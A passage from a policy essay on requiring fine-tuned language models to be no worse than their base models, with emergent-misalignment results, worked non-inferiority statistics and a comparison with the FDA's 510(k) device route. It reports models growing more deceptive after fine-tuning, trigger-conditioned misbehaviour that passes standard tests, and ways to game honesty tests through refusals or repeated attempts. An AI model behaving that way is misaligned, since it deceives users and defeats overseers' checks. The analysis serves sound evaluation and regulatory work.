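In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment and measured its effect on truthfulness. GPT-4o's score on TruthfulQA fell from 75.5% to 63.5% after training on insecure code but rose to 83.0% after training on secure code. Its score on a deception test, where higher is better, fell from 51.4% to 26.9% with insecure code and stayed near 50% with secure code. A company that knew only that it had trained its model on programming tasks could not have predicted whether the model would become more or less truthful.

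The effect is less common than the first results suggested. Betley and colleagues selected their eight questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein report a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They also trained 12 open-weight models and found a consistent effect in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open-weight models in which the rate was well under 1%.

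Schreiber and Goldstein trained most models twice with different random seeds, and compared each version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. The insecure-code models scored significantly worse on TruthfulQA in 13 runs and showed broader misalignment in seven. Only five runs showed both. A developer who checked only for violent or power-seeking answers could easily miss a decline in truthfulness.

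Deception can also increase without much change in factual accuracy. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They compared each fine-tuned model with the instruction-tuned model it started from, as the duty requires. In the table, 0 means no change and 1 means the model went from its original rate of bad answers to giving only bad answers. The figures are averages across the datasets, and the last column covers eight kinds of behaviour, including the three shown.

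| Model | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Deception | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.641 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.446 | 0.306 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.583 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.425 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

After fine-tuning, Gemma 4 invented almost no more facts and became barely more sycophantic, but it moved more than 40% of the way towards constant deception. The base models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of these questions, so the rise in percentage points is smaller. For a model that started at 50%, a score of 0.425 would mean a rise of about 21 percentage points, which would still be a serious loss that a test of factuality alone would miss.

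The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least overall, perhaps because their original training was better. Domingues and colleagues suggest another explanation for Qwen3.8. Because of its unusual design, LoRA reached the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers, so fine-tuning may have had less effect. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure the variation between runs that Schreiber and Goldstein saw.

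When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts with good replies, the average change was close to zero. This is the best evidence here that careful fine-tuning often does no harm, although they trained for a single epoch at a low learning rate.

### Repairing the model or only its score

Many fine-tuners would therefore pass a test, and some could show an improvement. But it is hard to predict which ones would fail, because the harm depends on what the model had already learned, how its makers trained it and which model they started from. Even accurate training text can cause it, so an exemption for companies that used reputable data would cover some models that had become worse.

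A fine-tuner whose model fails the test doesn't necessarily have to abandon the product. Self-distillation and FINCH require a new training run but no new data, and repairing neurons takes minutes. The fine-tuner can also stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that, in 11 of the 13 runs where the model got worse on TruthfulQA, an earlier copy avoided the decline. Those copies had learned 99% of the intended task on average. OpenAI's service doesn't provide such copies, so for GPT-4o they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the task.

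These figures are probably too optimistic for a company facing the duty. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a copy as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code. It is harder to show that a copy is no worse than its base model. Betley and colleagues are also more doubtful about stopping early. In their runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, skill at the task kept improving as misalignment grew, so they saw no simple point at which to stop. A fine-tuner also has to measure when the damage begins in order to stop before it, so much of the work of repair is the same testing that the duty would require.

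A repair can also raise a model's score without improving the model. In one of their comparisons, Shi and colleagues mixed some "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA training data. Averaged over five honesty tests, the model's F1 score, a common measure of how well it picks out unanswerable questions, rose from 52% with ordinary fine-tuning to 64%. But the model now declined far more questions of both kinds, and the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 31 percentage points to 6. A model that declines every question gets an F1 score of 67% on a test where half the questions are unanswerable, and this model scored almost exactly that on three of the five tests.

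A company that only wanted to pass could do on purpose what Shi and colleagues did without trying to cheat. It could also leave the problem in place for situations that the test doesn't cover. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some attempted repairs accidentally produced models that passed standard tests but became misaligned again in certain contexts. Schreiber and Goldstein saw something similar in the copy of Qwen3-235B whose training they had stopped early, which behaved much like the fully trained version when they used adversarial prompts.

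An honesty test would therefore have to penalise a model both for inventing answers and for declining questions it can answer. It would also need questions the fine-tuner had not seen, including some that resemble the training data, because a hidden problem is most likely to reappear on those.

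## A non-inferiority test worked with numbers

Whether it is fair to demand a test like this depends on how many questions it needs, how often a good model would fail it and what it costs. A hypothetical example gives rough answers. An electricity supplier fine-tunes an open-weight model on 5,000 call-centre conversations to advise customers on bills, meters and refunds. The test questions cover things both models could know without the company's documents, such as what a standing charge is or what to do about a tripped breaker. The base model answers 85% of them correctly, and the supplier has to show that the fine-tuned model is less than two percentage points worse.

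### The hypothesis and the margin

With a margin of two points, the tester works with these hypotheses:

> loss = base model's accuracy − derivative model's accuracy
>
> assumption to reject: the loss is 2 points or more
>
> conclusion if she rejects it: the loss is less than 2 points

She calculates a 95% confidence interval for the loss, and the model passes if the whole interval lies below two points. A model that is exactly two points worse then has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. The US Food and Drug Administration uses the same rule, set out in its guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

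A supplier has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, if the interval reached 2.4 points, it could choose a margin of 2.5 and pass. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages margins set afterwards, because nobody can convincingly show that the data didn't influence them. This already happens in AI research. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, added a seven-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after its authors had seen the main results. It correctly calls that analysis exploratory.

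Choosing the margin is harder, and FDA does it in two steps. It first uses past trials to make a cautious estimate, called M1, of how much better the established drug is than a placebo. It then decides how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose, and this amount, called M2, is the margin. When FDA assessed reteplase, a drug for heart attacks, earlier trials had shown that the established drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 allowing for chance. FDA judged that a new drug should keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out a larger loss, and FDA approved reteplase.

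A weaker model can serve a similar purpose in a chatbot test to a placebo in a drug trial. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which tests compressed programming models, sets a margin of three points and reports that moving from a 3-billion- to a 7-billion-parameter model gained at least 5.2 points. A loss from compression within that margin therefore couldn't erase the larger model's advantage. If the supplier's base model scored six points higher than a cheaper model the supplier could have used, a margin of two points would preserve two-thirds of that advantage.

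The European Medicines Agency wouldn't accept this as a complete justification. It argues that a fraction means little without working out how the loss would affect patients. The supplier answers 50,000 questions a month, so a drop of two percentage points could mean up to 1,000 more wrong answers. That may be tolerable for questions about meter-reading dates but not for questions about exposed wiring, so safety questions probably need their own margin.

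This remains a judgement, and drug companies have complained about it for years. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that companies found M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined in FDA's 2010 draft, and that the final version gave no new definition. Software researchers have an even weaker basis for their margins. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) applied the drug regulators' test to models that choose among options supplied by a program. They preregistered a margin of two points, but chose it because it was the smallest that 2,000 questions could resolve. They acknowledge this and advise anyone for whom mistakes have serious consequences to use a smaller margin. The European draft warns against this practice of defining an "arbitrary achievable margin".

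Fine-tuners will prefer a wide margin, so a regulator would have to set it, at least for each broad kind of use. The regulator would also have to decide whether a friendlier or cheaper model should get a wider one. FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with a demonstrated advantage, such as better safety. Under the stricter European draft, hoped-for advantages can't widen the margin beforehand, but regulators may weigh proven ones when they decide whether to approve the drug. The European approach seems better suited to chatbots, since almost every fine-tuner expects its model to be better at something.

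### How many questions it takes

The supplier should put the same questions to both models. Most will get the same verdict from each, right or wrong, and tell the tester nothing about the loss. What matters is how many answers are newly wrong (the base model was right and the derivative is wrong) and how many are newly right. Suppose the models differ in this way on 10% of questions. If they are in truth equally accurate, the number of questions needed is:

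> (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of questions that differ ÷ margin²
>
> = 7.84 × 0.10 ÷ 0.02² = 1,960

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% risk of passing a bad model, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of passing a model as good as its base (80% power). Pairing removes the error that comes from one model getting harder questions than the other. If the supplier instead gave each model its own random set, one set might happen to be harder, so it would need about 5,000 questions for each model.

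Both the margin and the share of differing answers have a large effect on the size of the test:

| Margin | 5% differ | 10% differ | 20% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,680 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 436 | 871 | 1,742 |
| 4 points | 245 | 490 | 980 |

If the fine-tuned and base models differ on 10% of questions, the smallest workable margin is about four points with 500 questions and about eight with 125. Ibrahim and colleagues detected a loss of about seven points using sets of these two sizes, but such sets would be too small to show that a good model is no more than two points worse than its base.

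All these figures assume that the supplier's model is really as good as its base model. If it is really one point worse, it is only one point inside the margin, and the test needs about 7,800 questions to give it the same 80% chance of passing. A slightly worse model can therefore pass, but its maker needs a much larger test.

The supplier can estimate the share of differing answers in a small pilot, using questions left out of the real test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives formulas for planning a test from pilot data, including a non-inferiority test of two models on the same questions. Its main warning is about similar questions. If the supplier writes 200 questions and rewords each ten ways, it has 2,000 prompts, but a model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too. With a correlation of 0.3 between versions, the 2,000 prompts carry about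 as much information as 540 separate questions. A tester who ignores this gets an interval that is too narrow and may pass a model that should fail.

Scores also vary by chance because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Chandrahas (2026) writes in *evalci* that a model's score can change between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The supplier could ask each question several times and average the results, or ask the base model every question twice to see how often its two answers differ.

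Guessing on multiple-choice questions is another source of chance. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that a model can guess right before training and wrong afterwards, which looks like forgetting although the model never knew the answer. Guessing can also hide real losses. On a four-option test, a model that forgets an answer still guesses it correctly a quarter of the time, so an observed loss of two points can mean that it has forgotten about 2.7% of the answers.

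### Reading the result

Suppose the supplier runs the test on 2,000 questions and gets this:

| | Derivative right | Derivative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base right | 1,590 | 110 |
| Base wrong | 90 | 210 |

The new model has lost 110 correct answers and gained 90, a net loss of 20, or 1.0 point. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4. The model fails the non-inferiority test because the interval extends past the two-point margin. The supplier could still truthfully report no significant loss of accuracy, because the interval also includes zero.

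With 8,000 questions and the same proportions, the loss is still 1.0 point, but the interval shrinks to between 0.3 and 1.7. The model now passes, but it is also significantly worse than its base model because the interval no longer includes zero. These results are compatible because the regulator decided in advance to accept a loss of this size. The FDA includes the same situation among its examples of possible trial results. A company whose model passed in this way shouldn't be able to advertise it as "as accurate as the original", and publishing the interval along with the verdict would make that claim easy to check.

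The FDA sometimes accepts a drug that narrowly misses M2, such as one shown to keep 48% of the old drug's benefit instead of 50%. This flexibility works when experts examine each application, but it would be much harder to apply consistently to thousands of fine-tuned models. The supplier's 2.4 would probably have to count as a fail, and the supplier could then run a larger test.

The net loss also hides most of the 200 changes, since the supplier's model does worse on 110 questions and better on 90. The 90 improvements don't help customers who ask one of the 110. Harmon and colleagues say the same of knowledge in general, that remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressing models turned about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, so overall accuracy barely moved. Models tend to be less sure of their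 wrong answers, so those answers change more easily.

The supplier should therefore publish the newly wrong answers by topic. If 40 of the 110 concern refunds, it has a problem that a one-point average doesn't reveal. It can't easily test every topic separately, though, because with 200 questions on refunds, the smallest workable margin would be more than six points.

### Ten tests, or five models in a row

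The duty covers factuality and honesty, which a cautious regulator might split into ten measures. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its base on all ten and has an 80% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so about nine in ten such models would fail. Real measures overlap, so the true chance of passing would be higher, but even two independent measures reduce it to 64%.

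The supplier can solve this by using more questions. For an 80% chance of passing both of two measures, it needs about 2,600 questions on each. For the same chance of passing all of ten measures, it needs about 3,900 on each, or 39,000 in total. A regulator that keeps adding measures to be safe may mainly exclude companies that can't afford large tests.

Requiring a pass on every measure doesn't make it easier for a bad model to pass, but letting a fine-tuner try repeatedly does. If the supplier trains 20 versions that are each exactly two points worse and tests each on fresh questions, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The supplier would then release that version with a genuine certificate. To prevent this, a regulator could require fine-tuners to register each test before running it, and could make the standard stricter with every attempt. Such corrections can change a verdict.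 *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* tested several sizes of model on 542 programming tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons. Two sizes then missed the usual 5% threshold, with p-values of 0.051.

Losses can add up across a chain of fine-tunes even when each model is within the two-point margin of the one before. If five successive models each lose just under two points, the last is nearly ten points worse than the original. That is the most the rule permits, and a model so close to the margin would rarely pass a test of ordinary size. It is more likely that five models would pass if each lost one point. If each were tested on about 7,800 questions, the chance that all five would pass is about one in three, and the last would be five points worse than the original. Medical device law has a similar weakness, because regulators may compare a new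 device with one that itself reached the market by comparison with an older one.

Keeping the total loss across five successive models under two points by tightening the margin at each step would require a margin of 0.4 points, and each test would take 49,000 questions. Comparing the fifth model directly with the original takes far fewer, although their answers will differ more often than those of a model and the one it was tuned from. If they differ on 25% of questions, a test with a two-point margin takes 4,900. The fine-tuner must also know which model the original was and still be able to run it.

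### Which questions to ask

The benchmarks researchers used in 2026 to look for this kind of damage are mostly several years old, and none was designed for pass-or-fail decisions about a single product. The margins in the table assume that 10% of answers differ.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weakness as a release test |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | Rarely touches the product's own subject |
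| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 817 questions, enough for a margin of about 3 points |
| HaluEval | Spotting an invented answer | Doesn't test what the model writes itself |
| MASK | Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | 1,500 cases, enough for a margin of about 2.3 points |
| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | Missed most of the damage from warmth training |

The choice of benchmark can decide whether a model passes, and a company free to choose its own would tend to pick one that shows little loss. When Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about fictional authors by ordinary fine-tuning, its score fell by 19.6 points on MMLU but by only 2.0 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Llama 3 8B, trained on the same facts, lost 3.6 points on MMLU, 0.3 on WinoGrande and 21.7 on a test of following instructions.

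Fine-tuning may weaken other aspects of a model more than its factual recall. *CapTrack* (2026) measured losses after training on legal and medical material and found the largest in robustness and the model's default behaviour. It concluded that general-knowledge tests give an incomplete picture. The supplier should therefore include questions that contain typing errors, questions from angry customers and questions that assume something false, such as that a smart meter doubles the bill.

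A non-inferiority test also needs questions that can detect a loss. In an ordinary drug trial, careless work tends to hide a drug's benefit, which hurts the company running the trial. The FDA warns that in a non-inferiority trial, careless work instead makes the two treatments look alike and can produce a false pass. A chatbot test of very easy questions could also produce a false pass, because both models would get nearly everything right.

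Drug researchers can guard against this by adding a placebo group, but withholding treatment from patients is often unethical. Adding a bad chatbot to a test harms nobody, so the supplier could run the same questions on a third model, deliberately damaged by a known amount, and count its own result only if the test detects that the damaged model is worse. It should also compare the base model's score with scores others have obtained for it, because a badly written prompt or a low limit on answer length could lower that score and make the derivative look good by comparison.

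### Passing without being as good

Refusals are the easiest way to make a fine-tuned model look better than it is. Suppose that fine-tuning makes the supplier's model decline 400 of the 2,000 questions, 200 that the base model got right and 200 that it got wrong, while its other answers stay the same. Wrong answers fall from 300 to 100, so the error rate drops from 15% to 5%. But correct answers also fall, from 1,700 to 1,500, and customers get less help than before. Counting only correct answers has the opposite fault, because it penalises a model for declining a question it can't answer when the base model guessed right by luck. The simplest solution is to require non-inferiority on both measures, so that the share of correct answers must not fall, and the share of wrong answers must not rise, by more than the margin.

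Leaked questions do more harm. TriviaQA has been public since 2017 and TruthfulQA since 2021, so current models have probably seen many of the questions and answers in training. If the base model has memorised an answer thoroughly, fine-tuning may leave that answer intact while damaging less familiar facts, and the test will miss the damage. If the questions are also in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model can even appear to improve.

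A hidden test set would prevent most of this. A regulator or an independent laboratory could keep the questions, run both models and return only the scores. This is easy with an open-weight model, which the laboratory can run on its own computers. If the laboratory can reach the model only through the company's servers, the company sees every question, so the laboratory has to retire the set after one use. A regulator cannot write hidden questions for every product, but it could keep a common set on general facts and honesty and let the supplier add its own questions on electricity, provided the supplier deposits them before training begins.

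Most tests also need a second model to mark the answers, and its mistakes can make a loss look smaller. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o and the human markers disagreed on at least one answer in ten. Suppose a grader mismarks a tenth of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones. The measured difference between the models is then a fifth smaller than the real one, so a true loss of 2.5 points looks like 2.0. A grader that is more lenient with one model's style could distort the result further, in either direction.

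People can correct much of this without marking all 4,000 answers. They can check the 200 questions on which the grader gave the two models different verdicts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They can also check a random sample of the other questions to estimate how many differences the grader missed.

Software that extracts answers can fail too. Harmon and colleagues examined models trained heavily on programming and found that some kept answering with a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside computer code. These models had become worse at following instructions but had not necessarily lost knowledge. A supplier whose model fails should read the answers newly marked wrong before retraining it.

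### Models that are meant to make things up

Some fine-tuners want their model to do worse than its base model in some respect. A games company may train a model to play a swindler, a novelist may want one that makes things up freely, and a medical school may want a simulated patient who conceals his drinking. A developer concerned about safety might remove a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. The duty applies to all of them, and most would fail the first test with a two-point margin.

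A simple exemption for fiction would be easy to abuse, because a companion app could call itself entertainment and still advise lonely users about their medication. It would be better to test such models outside the story. A model playing a swindler may lie, but when a player stops the game to ask whether a real drug is safe with alcohol, it should answer as accurately as its base model. If a developer has deliberately removed knowledge from a model, it could declare those topics in a separate list, and the tester would leave them out of the main score.

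Some fiction models will still fail, because training them to invent things has also made them less reliable at answering plain questions. The European draft suggests keeping the margin, reporting the failure, and then letting someone decide whether the product's proven advantages outweigh the loss. That would require a regulator with the power to make exceptions, which the duty as worded doesn't provide.

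### What the test would cost

Very little of the cost is computing. Assume that running the models and the grader costs $5 per million tokens, the words and parts of words that AI services charge for, and that a competent person costs $50 an hour. For one measure with 2,000 questions, the bill looks roughly like this:

| Task | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering and grading by models | 10 million tokens | $50 |
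| Checking 400 questions by hand | 20 hours | $1,000 |
| Writing 2,000 questions with verified answers | 333 hours | $16,700 |

Testing both factuality and honesty, with 2,600 questions on each, would cost a fine-tuner about $2,700 if the questions already existed and about $46,000 if the fine-tuner had to write them. These are rough estimates, and expert questions on medicine or law would cost several times more. The supplier could afford either sum. A student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend would pay far more for even the cheaper test than for the training. Brom and Weigang trained one of their small decision models on 4,000 examples in 17 seconds on a single graphics processor.

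Sharing the questions saves the most money. If 100 fine-tuners used the same set, each would pay about $430 to have it written. But the more often people use a set, the more likely it is to leak, and the more their choice of what to release will depend on its particular questions. So whoever ran the shared set would have to keep paying for new questions.

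## Substantial equivalence for medical devices

In the United States, most medical devices that need review before sale pass it by being compared with an existing device. The maker of a new glucose meter, for example, has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, which the law calls the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. This is the closest thing in existing law to a duty to be no worse than a base model, and after fifty years its weaknesses are well known.

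The route is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires companies to notify the FDA at least 90 days before they sell a new device. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, the least risky, are exempt from review, and most Class II devices go through 510(k). Class III devices usually need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on its similarity to another product. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, counts 2,895 clearances through 510(k) and 44 premarket approvals in fiscal year 2013.

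### The comparison, step by step

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the review as a flowchart, which comes down to six questions:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the predicate legally marketed? | Continue | Not equivalent |
| Do both devices have the same intended use? | Continue | Not equivalent |
| Do they have the same technology? | Equivalent | Continue |
| Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Not equivalent | Continue |
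| Are the maker's test methods acceptable? | Continue | Not equivalent |
| Do the data show equivalence? | Equivalent | Not equivalent |

A device can serve as a predicate if it was on sale before 28 May 1976, when the current law took effect, if the FDA has moved it out of Class III, or if it was itself cleared through 510(k). A maker may cite several predicates but may not "split" them by claiming the same purpose as one device and the same technology as another with a different purpose. A duty on fine-tuners would need a similar rule. Otherwise a company could compare its model with one base model on factuality and with another, less honest one on honesty.

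The FDA interprets "intended use" broadly. Plates for fractures in the middle of a long bone have the same intended use as plates for fractures at the ends, because both hold broken long bones together. A use becomes new when the FDA can no longer answer the important safety questions by comparing the device with its predicate. The guidance gives the example of a surgical device that the FDA had cleared for destroying heart tissue. Its maker now wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which would require the surgeon to burn a maze-like pattern of lines into the heart. The earlier clearance had established that the device could destroy tissue safely, but not that destroying so much of it would help these patients.

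The fourth question is whether new technology brings a new kind of danger. If the predicate is a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos and the new device uses a laser, somebody has to find out what the heat does to the embryo, which wasn't a concern with the mechanical tool. The FDA rarely rejects a device at this step. When it does, or when it finds a new intended use, the maker has to seek premarket approval or use a route called De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. A maker that fails only because its data were inadequate can apply again with better data.

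By law, the FDA may ask for no more evidence than it needs. Reviewers consider the device's description first, then laboratory tests, then animal studies, and ask for data from patients only if these aren't enough to establish substantial equivalence. In 2014 the agency's Office of Device Evaluation was asking for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions. The usual reasons were a changed use, a large difference in technology, or a risk that laboratory tests couldn't reproduce. One of the guidance's examples resembles fine-tuning. A maker that changes how the software in a glucose meter or pulse oximeter analyses the patient's body may have to test the device on patients to show that it performs as well as the previous version.

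A later draft, FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), adds another reason, a newly discovered or increased risk in the predicate. It also specifies that tests of whether people can use a device correctly don't count as clinical data.

### Worse in one respect, better in another

A new device can be riskier than its predicate but work better, or be safer but work less well. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) explains what reviewers do in such cases:

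| | Higher risk | Same or lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Same or higher benefit** | Weigh one against the other | Generally equivalent |
| **Lower benefit** | Generally not equivalent | Weigh one against the other |

The guidance gives simplified examples. A powered cutter for spinal surgery cuts deeper than its predicate, which puts nerve roots and arteries at more risk. The FDA would probably still find it equivalent, because an animal study shows that injuries are unlikely and operations are shorter, and the label tells surgeons how to choose the right size. A low-power laser for toenail fungus is safer than its predicate, but the FDA would probably reject it because it cures fewer people and the maker's data are inconsistent.

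In another example, the maker of a synthetic condom runs a non-inferiority trial against a latex one, which is the kind of test that the proposed duty requires. The main measure combines slippage and breakage. The synthetic condom passes, although it slips slightly more often. Similarly, the electricity supplier's model passed on 8,000 questions despite being measurably worse than its base.

The duty is stricter than this guidance because a model has to pass on factuality and honesty separately, even if it does better in other ways. Under the FDA's approach, the diabetes company could argue that patients keep using a warm chatbot for longer and that this outweighs a few more errors. The toenail laser case suggests that such an argument would need good data. An expert would also have to judge each case, as with models that narrowly miss the margin.

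### UpDoc, a chatbot that the FDA compared with a calculator

UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting dose and the rules for adjusting it. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app gives instructions for the next dose. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) on 23 December 2025.

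The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin app with a keypad and no conversation. FDA classes it as a drug dose calculator and cleared it on 4 February 2019 (FDA, 2019). FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc compares the two in a short table, which marks intended use, users, setting and prescription status as "Same". The only difference in the table is which insulins each product supports.

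The company's own summary, which FDA (2025) released with the clearance letter, lists voice and chat, symptom reports and extra safety features among the key differences between UpDoc and D-Nav. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Some dosing limits also differ. D-Nav raises a dose at most once a week, while UpDoc can raise it every three to ten days, depending on the insulin and the doctor's instructions.

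UpDoc's evidence consisted of software documentation, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product without dangerous mistakes. The FDA summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". An earlier randomised trial at Stanford tested a voice assistant for adjusting insulin. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) describes that trial as the product's clinical origin, but neither summary cites it.

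Neither summary mentions a language model either. That information came from UpDoc (2026), which announced on 25 June that its product was the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". According to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. This is probably why a calculator could serve as the predicate, since the part that sets the insulin dose does much the same job in both products.

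The conversation still matters, because the algorithm depends on what the language model passes to it. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, thinks the greatest risk from the model is that it extracts the wrong facts. Suppose a patient says, "I was going to take twelve units last night but fell asleep", and the app records twelve units as taken. The algorithm will then work correctly, but from a false record. Unlike a keypad, a language model can misinterpret a sentence or give a patient false reassurance. The FDA could still reasonably have treated this as an old question about data entry, since people also mistype numbers on a keypad. The public summaries don't include the FDA's reasoning on this point or an error rate for the conversation. The published comparison is between two ways of calculating a dose, so UpDoc is a poor precedent for testing a chatbot's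 truthfulness.

The missing information also misled people whose job is to follow the subject. On 10 June 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) told members of Congress that the agency "does not appear to have authorized" any device with generative AI. The FDA had cleared UpDoc more than five months earlier, but the company didn't announce the clearance until 15 days after the report, and a researcher couldn't have learned from the published documents that the "Conversation Service" they describe was a language model. The FDA keeps a list of AI-enabled devices, but IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) quotes the agency's plan to "explore methods to identify and tag" those built on large general-purpose models, which suggests that the list doesn't reliably identify them yet. Even after the announcement, Innolitics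 was at first unsure whether it referred to the December clearance or a newer one.

A fine-tuner's published test result could be just as uninformative. To be useful, it would have to name the base model, the exact version of each model and any system prompt.

### Weak predicates and long chains

A device equivalent to a poor device is also poor. The FDA calls the 510(k) standard "comparative" and says that reviewers rely in part on the agency's earlier finding that the predicate was reasonably safe and effective. But some predicates went on sale before the 1976 law introduced this kind of review. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which the FDA had asked to examine the 510(k) route, concluded that the route could not ensure that devices were safe and effective. Shapiro reports that the institute recommended scrapping it.

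A device can't serve as a predicate if the FDA took it off the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. But companies start almost all recalls themselves, according to Shapiro, and the FDA has ordered only a handful. So a device that its maker recalled because of a dangerous design can apparently still serve as a predicate. The FDA encourages applicants to disclose whether their predicate has had a design-related recall, but doesn't require it. UpDoc states in its summary that d-Nav has had no such recalls.

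Small losses can also add up along a chain of predicates, as they can along a chain of fine-tuned models. But 510(k) has no general numerical margin, so it is harder to work out how large the total loss could be. Until 1990 a maker had to trace its chain of predicates back to a device from before 1976. Congress then dropped that requirement, which let makers compare new products with modern ones. Neither version of the rule required a direct test against the first device in the chain.

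UpDoc's legal category shows how different the products in one category can become. The regulation is titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator" and originally covered software and devices for estimating how well someone's lungs should work. Innolitics found that it now also covers drug dose calculators and software that guides burn treatment. Nobody has shown that broadening the category made any of these products worse, but a reader who knew only its name could not tell that it now includes a chatbot.

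The best-known case of harm involves artificial hips with a metal ball and a metal socket. Many failed early when metal debris damaged the surrounding tissue, and surgeons had to replace them. These hips belonged to Class III, so Congress had meant them to go through premarket approval. But the FDA was slow to finish classifying the devices that were already on sale in 1976, and until it did, new versions could use 510(k). In 2014 about two dozen types of Class III device still could. Shapiro calls this a "transitional problem" that has no bearing on how 510(k) works for moderate-risk devices. He is right that the hips should have gone through premarket approval, but by 2014 the transition had lasted 38 years.

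Recall statistics are harder to interpret. Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) linked 510(k) devices to a disproportionate share of the most serious recalls, though Shapiro disputes this finding. Newspapers also reported that most recalled devices had come through the easier 510(k) route. But about 98% of reviewed devices come through that route, so most recalls would involve them even if they were no more dangerous than the rest. A fair comparison would use recalls per device on the market. It would also have to allow for devices with premarket approval being riskier to begin with, which makes a low recall rate among them more impressive.

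### What critics would put in its place

Shapiro, a Washington lawyer, defends 510(k) mainly by pointing to the FDA's struggle with the alternative, performance standards. In 1976 Congress expected the comparison to play a small, temporary part. The FDA was supposed to write standards that every Class II device of a given type would have to meet, but it has issued very few. Just sorting the existing types of device into classes took 14 years. In Shapiro's account, Congress had greatly overestimated how well an agency could direct an entire industry from Washington.

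The regulation puts UpDoc's category in Class II under the heading "performance standards" but, as Innolitics points out, lacks the detailed requirements found in many newer regulations. Reviewers had to judge UpDoc mostly by comparing it with d-Nav and checking its documentation.

Comparison has advantages over a system of standards that never get written. It lets reviewers concentrate on what has changed, and it can adapt to new technology without new legislation. Both advantages would carry over to language models. No regulator has decided how accurate a chatbot must be about tax or gardening, but anyone can already put the same questions to a base model and its derivative.

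One part of the defence doesn't apply to fine-tuned models. Comparing a device with a predicate makes sense because somebody has already judged the predicate, or at least its type, to be acceptable. No regulator has made that judgement about the truthfulness of base models, so a fine-tuned model that matches its base model is only as truthful as whatever the upstream developer chose to publish.

### A minimum standard beside the comparison

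The device rules can help us decide when a comparison with the base model is enough. The electricity supplier's chatbot still answers everyday questions, so its purpose has barely changed and it makes sense to ask whether it is any worse than its base model. The diabetes company gives its model a new and more dangerous job, and as with the heart device, a comparison can't show whether the product is good enough for that job. It may answer insulin questions as well as a general chatbot and still not be good enough for someone deciding how much to inject.

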